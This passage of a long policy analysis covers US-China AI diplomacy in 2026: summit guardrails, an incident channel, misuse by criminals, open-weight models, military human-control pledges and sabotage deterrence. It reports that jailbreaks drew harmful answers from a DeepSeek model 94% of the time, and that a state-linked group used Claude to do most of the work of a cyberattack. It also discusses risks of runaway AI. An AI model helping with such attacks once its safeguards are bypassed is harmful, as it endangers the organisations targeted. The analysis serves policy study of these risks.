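The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

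Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting leaves out the guardrails, the dialogue and the incident channel. According to Xinhua, Trump proposed closer cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", which sounds more like trade than preventing a catastrophe. Bessent presented a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date separate from the summit, and there seem to be no later reports of a separate round. They may have counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue, met quietly or missed the date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

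Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five results for them. The public record up to early December shows that the two sides have settled little of what it proposed.

| Proposed result | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in principle; no public rules for using it |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | None reported |
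| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A broader dialogue, due to meet in November; no public commitment to discuss pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None reported |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | None reported; the two governments describe the talks differently |

Even the incident channel is still mostly a plan. Neither government has said who will staff it, which incidents they must report, or what either should do after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether the attack on Hugging Face would have had to be reported. No Chinese system was involved, but a model capable of that attack might have entered a Chinese network next. Alerts may come too late to help if the threshold for reporting is too high, and officials may learn to ignore them if it is too low.

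### What Washington seems to believe

Trump has become more willing to talk about guardrails, but he has said little to suggest he fears losing control of AI. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

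The guardrails that Trump's supporters and officials describe seem aimed mainly at what people might do with AI. Salvador (2026) wrote in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, an America First Policy Institute article, that the discussion in May covered biology, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, among other areas. Before the September talks, American officials suggested asking laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. This arrangement might catch a runaway model, but only if the model carried out a cyberattack.

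Bessent's position is harder to interpret. On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this describes a trust dilemma, because China's conduct is the only obstacle to a pause that he names. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American position, but accepts that it might not. Trump's remark six days later makes a change less likely, because a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to make sacrifices to prevent it, whatever China does.

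Trump's public statements therefore put him closest to the third belief in the first table, that the risk is negligible everywhere. Xi's statements and the CCTV post fit better with the second, that the danger is mainly in the other country's laboratories. If these impressions are right, Washington would be harder to persuade than Beijing, the opposite of what Bessent said. But these impressions are based on a few public remarks, and Xi may be thinking of other kinds of control.

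### Regime survival against distrust

The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take loss of control seriously. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders feel confident about their own laboratories and worry more about an American company releasing an unsafe model under pressure from investors. If so, they should want to know what Washington is doing about that risk, and the two governments could discuss it without trusting each other.

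This is a good reason for Beijing to talk but a weaker one for it to restrain its own developers. A government confident in its own laboratories will mainly want the other country to slow down. The Party's wish to survive could even make it race if, as Brundage and Werner warned, it came to see American AI as a threat to its rule.

Some doubt that even the incident channel will work. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarised by EconoTimes, takes Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. But he warns that the United States and China share neither criteria for an alert nor an understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he too says distrust could get in the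 way.

Distrust weakens an alert. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI system inside an electricity company's network and think there is a 20% chance that it got there by accident. Washington then sends an alert saying that it did. If the officials believe that the United States would always report an accident and never lie about an attack, the alert will convince them that this was an accident. If they think the United States would send the same alert to cover up half of its attacks, their estimate rises only to about 33%. The United States could make its alert more convincing by sharing technical records, but these might reveal how its best models work.

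Distrust has not kept the two governments from talking so far, and the Center for American Progress was right that they could begin without trust. Distrust may become a bigger obstacle when one government has to believe an alert from the other, or slow its own developers based on the other's promise.

### Conduct that would show real belief

Either government can endorse human control of AI without believing that losing it is a real danger, so their actions would be better evidence than their statements. If one of them slowed its own developers for fear of losing control of their systems, without waiting for its rival, that would show it took the danger from its own country's AI seriously.

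The Trump administration has done something similar, but possibly for other reasons. According to the Center for American Progress, it has created what amounts to a secret licensing system. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for several weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions cost American companies business, which suggests that officials see some danger in AI. But a government worried only about hackers might impose the same restrictions. They also apply to the release of models, and the models in the July incidents had not been released. A government afraid of losing control would have to regulate what companies do before release, including how far they let AI systems develop their own successors.

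A government worried mainly about its rival's laboratories could show this by letting foreign inspectors into its own in exchange for access to the other side's. A government that dismissed the danger would have little reason to accept inspections or a slowdown, but it might still join a dialogue and an incident channel, because these require it to give up almost nothing. The measures Washington and Beijing have agreed to so far are therefore compatible with all three beliefs.

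Less demanding steps would also help show what each government believes about the danger. They could name the officials who will answer the incident channel, agree on whether past cases such as the Hugging Face attack should trigger it, and rehearse an alert. The first government to report an accident that its rival had not discovered would be accepting embarrassment, and perhaps giving away secrets, for the sake of safety. Bessent could also turn his remark about pausing into an offer by stating what China would have to do, and let the United States verify, before American developers slowed down. Beijing's answer would be better evidence of what it believes than another call for human control.

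## Misuse by terrorists and criminals, and the dispute over open models

Diplomats and researchers often start with non-state misuse because no government wants terrorists to release a pathogen in its cities or criminals to shut down its hospitals. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks among the dangers that China and the United States share. ITIF, an American technology think tank, gives almost the same two examples. Sun lists chips, computing power and models as areas of competition, but some of the models that help China compete are also easy for attackers to misuse.

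### The least guarded model

Attackers will prefer a capable model that doesn't refuse, whichever country it comes from. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a reprinted Foreign Affairs essay, cites US government tests of R1-0528, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Standard methods of getting round a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The testers work for a government that wants American models to win, and newer Chinese models may refuse more often.

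Suppose that these percentages are the chances that each model helps an attacker. Suppose also that an attack succeeds half of the time with the American model's help, but only a fifth of the time with help from the less capable Chinese one. (The success rates are invented.)

| | Success using the American model | Success using the Chinese model | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards | 4% | 19% | 19% |
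| American model helps half as often | 2% | 19% | 19% |
| Chinese model refuses as often as the American one does now | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The American developer's extra work doesn't stop the attacker, who uses the Chinese model anyway. Better safeguards on the Chinese model would protect everyone. But much of the benefit would go to people outside China, so Beijing has less reason to insist on those safeguards than the world as a whole does.

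### The Brookings-Tsinghua essays

Kyle Chan predicts in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI will give small groups abilities that only states and armies used to have. A gang could, for example, set hundreds of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a bank's network, or rehearse an attack against a simulation of the bank's defences. Chan's essay and three replies come from members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. He makes three proposals for dealing with these threats.

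He first suggests common safety guidelines for models in both countries, including limits on the information the models provide about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for whichever country's systems are less restrictive.

He also proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as their methods, sample prompts, likely aims and possibly their identities. Someone blocked by an American company may turn to a Chinese one, and neither company would see the whole pattern. The two governments have shared some information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before. But they would have to agree on who counts as malicious. Chinese testers have treated hazardous chemicals as one more kind of forbidden content, so Beijing might also ask for the names of people who wrote banned political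 material.

Finally, Chan proposes emergency channels. Attackers might disguise an attack on one country as the work of the other, and officials could use a hotline to identify the source before anyone retaliated. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could serve this purpose, although it would help only once an attack was under way.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these ideas but doubts that they will be enough. Arms inspectors look for large, distinctive facilities, but biological laboratories and computers can operate without them. Governments have never managed to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon thinks efforts to catch illicit activity will probably succeed only if the major powers share a purpose and don't use advanced technologies against each other. He therefore urges China and Taiwan to find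 a way to coexist that both can accept.

His doubts apply more to secret laboratories than to models that anyone can use. The US government tested DeepSeek's model without inspecting anything in China, because it could download the weights. Either country could check most of a promise about released models the same way, even if relations were bad.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, sets three conditions for cooperation:

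- **It should address specific problems.** The two countries could work on AI-assisted break-ins at hospitals or the design of pathogens without agreeing on political values.
- **It should proceed in small steps.** They could start by each adopting safeguards for chemical and biological answers, and by discussing imagined crises in unofficial meetings.
- **It should be compatible with development.** Safeguards should target clearly dangerous uses without widening the technology gap between rich and poor countries.

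Chan's proposals meet the first two conditions fairly easily. The third is harder to meet because Qi Haotian opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", and a rule against publishing the weights of very capable models could be such a limitation.

Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, argues that even full cooperation between the United States and China would not be enough. Governments have kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling the materials, but AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use everywhere. Attackers could use a third country's systems, so Zheng wants the two countries to agree on red lines and then promote them through the United Nations. Zheng thinks misuse is easier to discuss than military or economic affairs, because the aim is to restrict third parties and neither country has to hold back its own AI. That holds for hotlines and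 sharing information about criminals, but keeping an open-weight model's capabilities from third parties would mean stopping its developer from publishing them.

### The protocol that Bessent announced

In May 2026 the two governments seemed ready to act on this common interest. During the Beijing summit Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Five days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a vaguer description than Bessent's. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest in talks to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software.

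Semafor reported that the idea of a dialogue divided people within both parties in Washington. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted to see the details, while others thought it could backfire.

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. This time trade negotiators took over most of the coordination because, according to the analysis from Fudan University, they already met often. The analysis predicts that the talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls. This arrangement may have kept the talks going, but trade negotiators are unlikely to know how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus.

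By July the subject had broadened, and officials were planning talks about the risks of frontier models and the tensions of the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The alert system that Bessent proposed in September was for incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The two governments' statements about AI after that month's summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, don't mention non-state actors. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised in November comes closest to his original plan. By early December neither government seemed to have published a protocol.

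The plan may have become part of the wider dialogue. But Beijing also had a reason to avoid Bessent's wording. Taken literally, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would mean never publishing the models' weights, since terrorists could download them too.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, after which each government would do what it thought sensible for its own reasons. The two sides would not negotiate limits. They cite as precedent the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither country made keeping human control conditional on the other doing the same. This approach is unlikely to produce expensive safeguards that mostly protect foreigners.

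### Biological misuse

Governments have little reason to want a contagious pathogen, because it could spread back to their own people, but they do want the underlying science. The tools that help researchers find new treatments can also help someone make a virus more contagious or more lethal. Chan considers software for designing proteins and viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) especially risky. A government can therefore restrict particular tasks and users without giving up a weapon it values, but it will resist rules that hold back medicine.

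Chinese institutions have paid more attention to this danger recently. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, according to QOSHE. Two months later Chinese authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework, warning that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop.

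The same essay proposes that the two countries compare how they run wet-lab studies, which measure whether AI helps people do real laboratory work. Researchers with different levels of training would attempt a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. The experimenters would check whether those with AI finished faster or more accurately than they could have using published papers. The results would be better evidence of danger than how often a model refuses, because a model can answer a forbidden question without helping much.

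AI is also only one of the things an attacker needs. Qi Haotian points out that biological design tools are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and materials are easy to get across borders. O'Hanlon suggests screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. If suppliers in every country did this, they could stop attackers regardless of which AI model had helped them, and China would not have to give up any AI customers.

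There is some precedent for the two countries' rules on biology growing more alike. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government praised him at first, but punished him after an international outcry and later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that children would inherit. China's rules now resemble those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. But China would give up much more by restricting open AI models than it did by restricting gene editing.

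### Criminal hacking

Cyberattacks are different because many governments want their own agencies to be able to carry them out but want to keep that ability from criminals. Defenders need the same ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains that a system that helps defenders find flaws may also help attackers exploit them faster. It recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while making more use of AI for defence.

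Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos. Instead of releasing the model to the public, it gave access to a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, so they could strengthen their systems. The group included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government later limited Mythos 5, a newer version, to approved American users.

Washington would want Chinese hospitals and banks to find the flaws in their software too if it cared more about stopping criminals than about rivalry with China, but a model that found flaws for a Chinese bank could also find them for Chinese intelligence agencies. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls sharing such models with China "politically radioactive". Chinese users can still install fixes that others make to widely used software, but those fixes don't cover programs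 used only in China.

Criminals, unlike a virus, can also choose their victims. A government may tolerate a gang that attacks only foreigners, or find its skills useful. Sharing information about suspects would therefore be harder than it is in terrorism cases. For example, an American company that reported a suspicious account to Beijing might be alerting a government that employs the hacker.

Governments share an interest in stopping hackers, but it is narrower than their shared interest in preventing a pandemic. They are most likely to agree about attacks that would hurt them whoever the target was, such as one that destabilised the world's financial system.

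### Two cases about open-weight models

The security case against open weights is that the developer loses control of the model. People who download it can modify it without the developer's knowledge, and can often remove its safeguards. In the earlier example, the attacker's best chance fell from 19% to 4% when a Chinese model refused as often as an American one. If the attacker can remove those refusals completely, the chance rises to 20%, slightly more than before the developer added them. To lower it, the developer would have to make the model itself less useful for attacks, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training.

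China shares this American worry. According to QOSHE, its safety framework of September 2025 warns that open-source foundation models make it easier for misuse to spread.

The case for access starts with the many people who benefit. Almost all of China's models are open, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chinese developers chose openness so that people at home and abroad would build on their technology. Asia Times reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. In the China Daily article, Zhou Bo, another Tsinghua researcher, presents open-source AI as part of China's help for developing countries. American companies also use Chinese models because they are cheaper and nearly as good, according to an Axios report cited in Zhang's (2026) Global Times article, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects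 anxiety*.

Open models also can't be withdrawn from users who have downloaded them. When US export controls took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June, a foreign hospital that relied on a downloaded model could have kept using it.

The two governments' interests can differ from each other's and from everyone else's. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth 10 points to China and 5 to users in other countries, and costs American developers 4 in lost sales. Misuse of the model will also do some expected harm, a fifth of it in China. Before counting this harm, the world gains 11 points, so it is better off if the harm is below 11. But China benefits as long as the harm is below 50, because it suffers only a fifth of it. American developers lose sales even if misuse does no harm.

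Between 11 and 50, China would publish a model that left the world worse off. Below 11, a US government that listened mainly to its own developers would oppose a model that left the world better off. So Chinese support for an open model and American opposition to it are both weak evidence about whether it is safe.

### American and Chinese rules on open models

The United States has no general restrictions on open-weight models. A Biden administration report in July 2024 recommended against such restrictions, and Trump's AI Action Plan a year later said open models had great "geostrategic value". Some officials have tried to impose what would amount to bans on foreign open models, and the strong performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July revived their efforts, according to the Axios report that Zhang describes.

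They had not succeeded by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The American response consisted of bans on government purchases of Chinese models, efforts to stop distillation, and support for American open models. These measures do more to help the United States compete and to secure government systems than to prevent misuse. Criminals, for example, can still download a Chinese model that federal agencies are banned from buying.

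In November the government also tightened Chinese companies' access to American chips, while American developers acted against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes these as threats to methods the Chinese companies had long relied on. If the restrictions slow those companies down, attackers and everyone else will have weaker models to download. Beijing has little reason to see the restrictions as safety measures.

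China's framework acknowledges the danger of open models, but Chinese developers still publish them. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not use safety talks to press for restrictions, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would rather the two countries worked on making open models harder to misuse, which is an unsolved technical problem. They also oppose any deal in which China limits its open models in return for better chips. Ruling out such a deal would keep the talks simple, but would leave China with little reason to accept a limit that mostly protected other countries.

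### What would count as convergence

Matching safeguards on the two countries' models would be the best evidence that their governments want to prevent the same attacks. To show that the safeguards match, testers in both countries would have to get similar results on the same biological and cyber tests. For an open-weight model, they should repeat the tests after trying to remove its safeguards, since an attacker would try to remove them too.

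The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which somewhat reduced the model's abilities. Moonshot made this decision itself, and a rival could choose differently. The step would be more significant if Beijing required it of all Chinese developers.

Sharing information would be a smaller test. If an American company blocked a user for seeking help with a pathogen, and Chinese developers received enough detail to block the same person, the two countries would be carrying out Chan's second proposal. Even for this, they would need the practical arrangements Sun wants, such as naming the departments responsible and deciding which incidents to report.

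A common limit on publishing weights would be much stronger evidence. The United States and China could agree that no developer in either country will publish a model that still gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon after attempts to make it safe. China would probably give up more, since it relies more on open models. The United States would have to hold its own open-weight developers to the same limit, or China could reasonably conclude that the real US objection was to Chinese models.

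## Military and cyber use by states themselves

Even if the United States and China agreed never to publish the weights of their most dangerous models, both governments could still use them. An AI system that finds flaws in a power company's software is a misuse risk when a criminal gang runs it. When an intelligence agency runs it, that agency's government considers it useful, but a rival government considers it hostile state use, so each government would like to keep its own system and limit the other's.

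How much states' interests conflict depends on what they fear. In war and espionage, one side's advantage is mostly the other side's loss. A drone that finds targets faster helps its owner about as much as it hurts the army it attacks, so the two sides have little to bargain over, although both might save money by buying fewer drones.

Rival states do share an interest in avoiding accidental escalation, since neither gains from it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If the Soviet Union had let the system retaliate by itself, both countries might have been destroyed over a technical fault.

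Countries have both conflicting and shared interests when power shifts suddenly. A country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage wants to continue and its rival wants to stop it, but both would rather avoid a war.

### Two statements on human control

US and Chinese agreements on military AI are mainly about accidents. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi committed to keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries. Both summaries also mentioned developing military AI prudently and responsibly, but that wording doesn't rule out anything specific.

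The nuclear commitment clearly covers the decision to launch, but not AI that interprets radar data or recommends a response. A president could keep full control of that decision and still start a nuclear war by believing a mistaken AI warning. Petrov had reasons to doubt his warning system, but a future officer may find it harder to doubt one that has nearly always been right.

Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. These promises are very different, because choosing which of 50 incoming drones to shoot down first is a military decision but hardly a major action.

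| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military actions, or possibly all military decisions |
| American account | Official summary of the meeting | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese account | Official summary, with the same commitment | No public confirmation by early December |
| Means of checking compliance | None | None |

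In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but that is not a promise about weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Even if the two governments agreed on wording, they would find it hard to verify compliance. Software determines whether a missile launcher waits for a person's order, and the launcher's owner could change that software after inspectors left. Neither government would show its rival how its nuclear command system works.

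A human can be involved in a decision to strike without having much control over it. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed the account.

Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about decisions to launch major operations, which political leaders want to make themselves anyway. He is less likely to be right about smaller decisions, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, especially if the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. A promise that covers more of these decisions could put the side that keeps it at a greater disadvantage.

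### What governments have signed and voted for

Wider negotiations give some evidence of how much each government would accept. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, which have produced non-binding declarations. The UN General Assembly has voted on several related resolutions, also non-binding. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records three votes on the same day in 2025.

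| Text | Date | Result | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit | February 2023 | About 60 countries endorsed it | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit | September 2024 | About 60 countries endorsed it | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | Against | Abstained | Against |
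| UN resolution on AI in the military domain | 1 December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Against | For, or absent | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Declaration, A Coruña summit | February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to accept tighter limits than their adversaries.

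The American position has changed the most. The General Assembly passed an earlier resolution on autonomous weapons on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States voted for it under Biden and against its successor a year later under Trump. It also voted against the resolution on AI in the military domain, although in that resolution the Assembly mainly decided to hold informal discussions in Geneva.

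The United States' votes on AI may reflect a general dislike of UN rules as much as any plan for AI weapons, so they do not show that it wants to hand decisions to machines. On the same day, the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 countries supported.

Britain and France joined the United States in opposing the nuclear resolution, but not the other two. In 2022 all three had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system. The three governments' votes are consistent with wanting humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons while using AI in the systems that inform them. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that every nuclear-armed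 state opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were among those that abstained.

Countries have also negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Any member of the convention can block a decision. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). The day before, American and Russian opposition had led diplomats to doubt that the countries would agree on anything, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

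The next step was a conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on new rules. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The majority could not outvote the states that opposed binding rules on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, describes the last night of talks. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an agreement with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.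 Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that the delegates committed to two more years of discussion but not to binding rules.

Neither account names China as one of the countries blocking stronger language. But China has proposed banning only the most extreme autonomous weapons, such as those that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can switch off, which few armies would want. It can also appear cooperative without accepting stricter limits, as long as it expects Russia and the United States to block them. A better test of China's position would be whether it accepts limits on weapons it plans to use when Russia and the United States are ready to accept the same limits.

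### Deterrence by sabotage

A ban on some autonomous weapons would not help much if a government feared that its rival was about to gain overwhelming power from AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can deter each other's bids for such power by threatening to sabotage them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

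Each country would watch the other's AI projects using spies and hackers. If one country's project seemed about to let AI rapidly improve itself without human researchers, the other would try to disable it. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and bomb the site as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

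Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage largely exists already, because data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make the situation safer by explaining in advance which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice and might sabotage it.

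A credible threat of sabotage changes countries' incentives to race, even if they do not like or trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country gets 4 for racing while its rival holds back and 3 if both hold back. If likely sabotage lowers the 4 to 2.5, both countries do best when both hold back, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Holding back alone also becomes less dangerous, because a country can still use sabotage to stop its rival from winning.

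Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government may not know when to act. It can see a large data centre, but may miss a better algorithm that lets a smaller centre do the same work. It may also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. AI could also take over research gradually, so that no single step seems to justify a war.

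The nuclear analogy is also weaker than the name suggests, because nuclear powers only have to threaten retaliation, while under the proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues a country has to attack first. It may have to attack again a year later, once its rival has repaired the damage, and the rival might retaliate.

Better security could make the worst case worse. Suppose a government would lose 100 points if its rival came to dominate it, and 100 points in a war. Hacking the rival's project has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of starting a war, while bombing it has a 90% chance of stopping it and a 50% chance of starting a war. If *q* is the probability that the project would otherwise bring dominance, hacking is worth 50*q* − 10 points and bombing is worth 90*q* − 50.

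| How sure the government is (*q*) | Current security | Hacking works only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 40% | Hack | Do nothing |
| 70% | Hack | Bomb |

Security that keeps out criminals and spies therefore prevents some attacks, but leaves a badly frightened government with only the violent option. Katzke and Futerman had a similar worry about protecting a project from Chinese spies. The proposal also needs the trailing country to take superintelligence seriously, and Rendall and colleagues doubt it would.

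These objections are stronger against relying on sabotage than against discussing it. The United States and China have opposing interests in who leads in AI, but each would benefit from knowing what the other would not tolerate. Neither seems to have said publicly which AI projects it would attack.

### Why hacking by states is the hardest case

The American and Chinese governments already hack each other, so an agreement on AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to limit something they both do and condemn. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases staying for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict. China denied this. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security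 Agency (NSA) of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had earlier shown the NSA breaking into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Some of the login details Claude reported obtaining did not work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

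Governments have agreed on some limits to cyber operations before. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans and Chinese recommended that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. But a state can hack into a power grid and wait there without damaging it. The same year, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. This was relatively easy for Washington, which said it did not do so anyway, and the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have declined for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

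A general ban on spying would be harder still, partly because nobody could verify it. Each government may also prefer both spying to neither spying, because it values what it learns more than what it loses. In the notation used earlier, P would then be greater than R, and the game would be what game theorists call deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Even perfect inspection would not help, because no other outcome would be better for both governments.

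States' interests are closer when an operation might escape its operators' control. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. An AI agent ordered to enter one network might also enter others, whose owners could mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. It is unclear whether Bessent would count such an operation as a "major military action" that needs a human decision.

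AI may also give governments less reason to keep software flaws secret. A spy agency that finds a flaw can use it for espionage or tell the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone. Suppose keeping the flaw secret is worth 10 points to the agency's country, but the country will lose 50 if its rival finds the same flaw and uses it first. Keeping it secret makes sense only while the chance of that is below 20%. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret collection each year. If rivals' AI systems search the same software much more thoroughly, the chance could rise well above 20%, and each government would then have a selfish reason to get more flaws fixed, except in software that only its rival uses.

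Nuclear command networks are the most promising target to put off limits. A country that found an intruder there might think its rival was preparing to disarm it, and might use its weapons before it lost them. Both governments would be safer if neither broke into the other's network, though each would like to know what is in it. But a skilled intruder may never be noticed, so each would have to rely on the other's fear of starting a nuclear war to keep intruders out.

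## Economic competition, and countries without frontier AI

Spying and war usually benefit one country by hurting another, but trade can leave both sides better off. Yet President Trump wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a post that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quoted just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. If he is right, the United States and China have as little to bargain over in AI markets as in espionage. Whether he is right depends on what the countries are competing for and how much each minds the other's gains.

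### What one country wins from another

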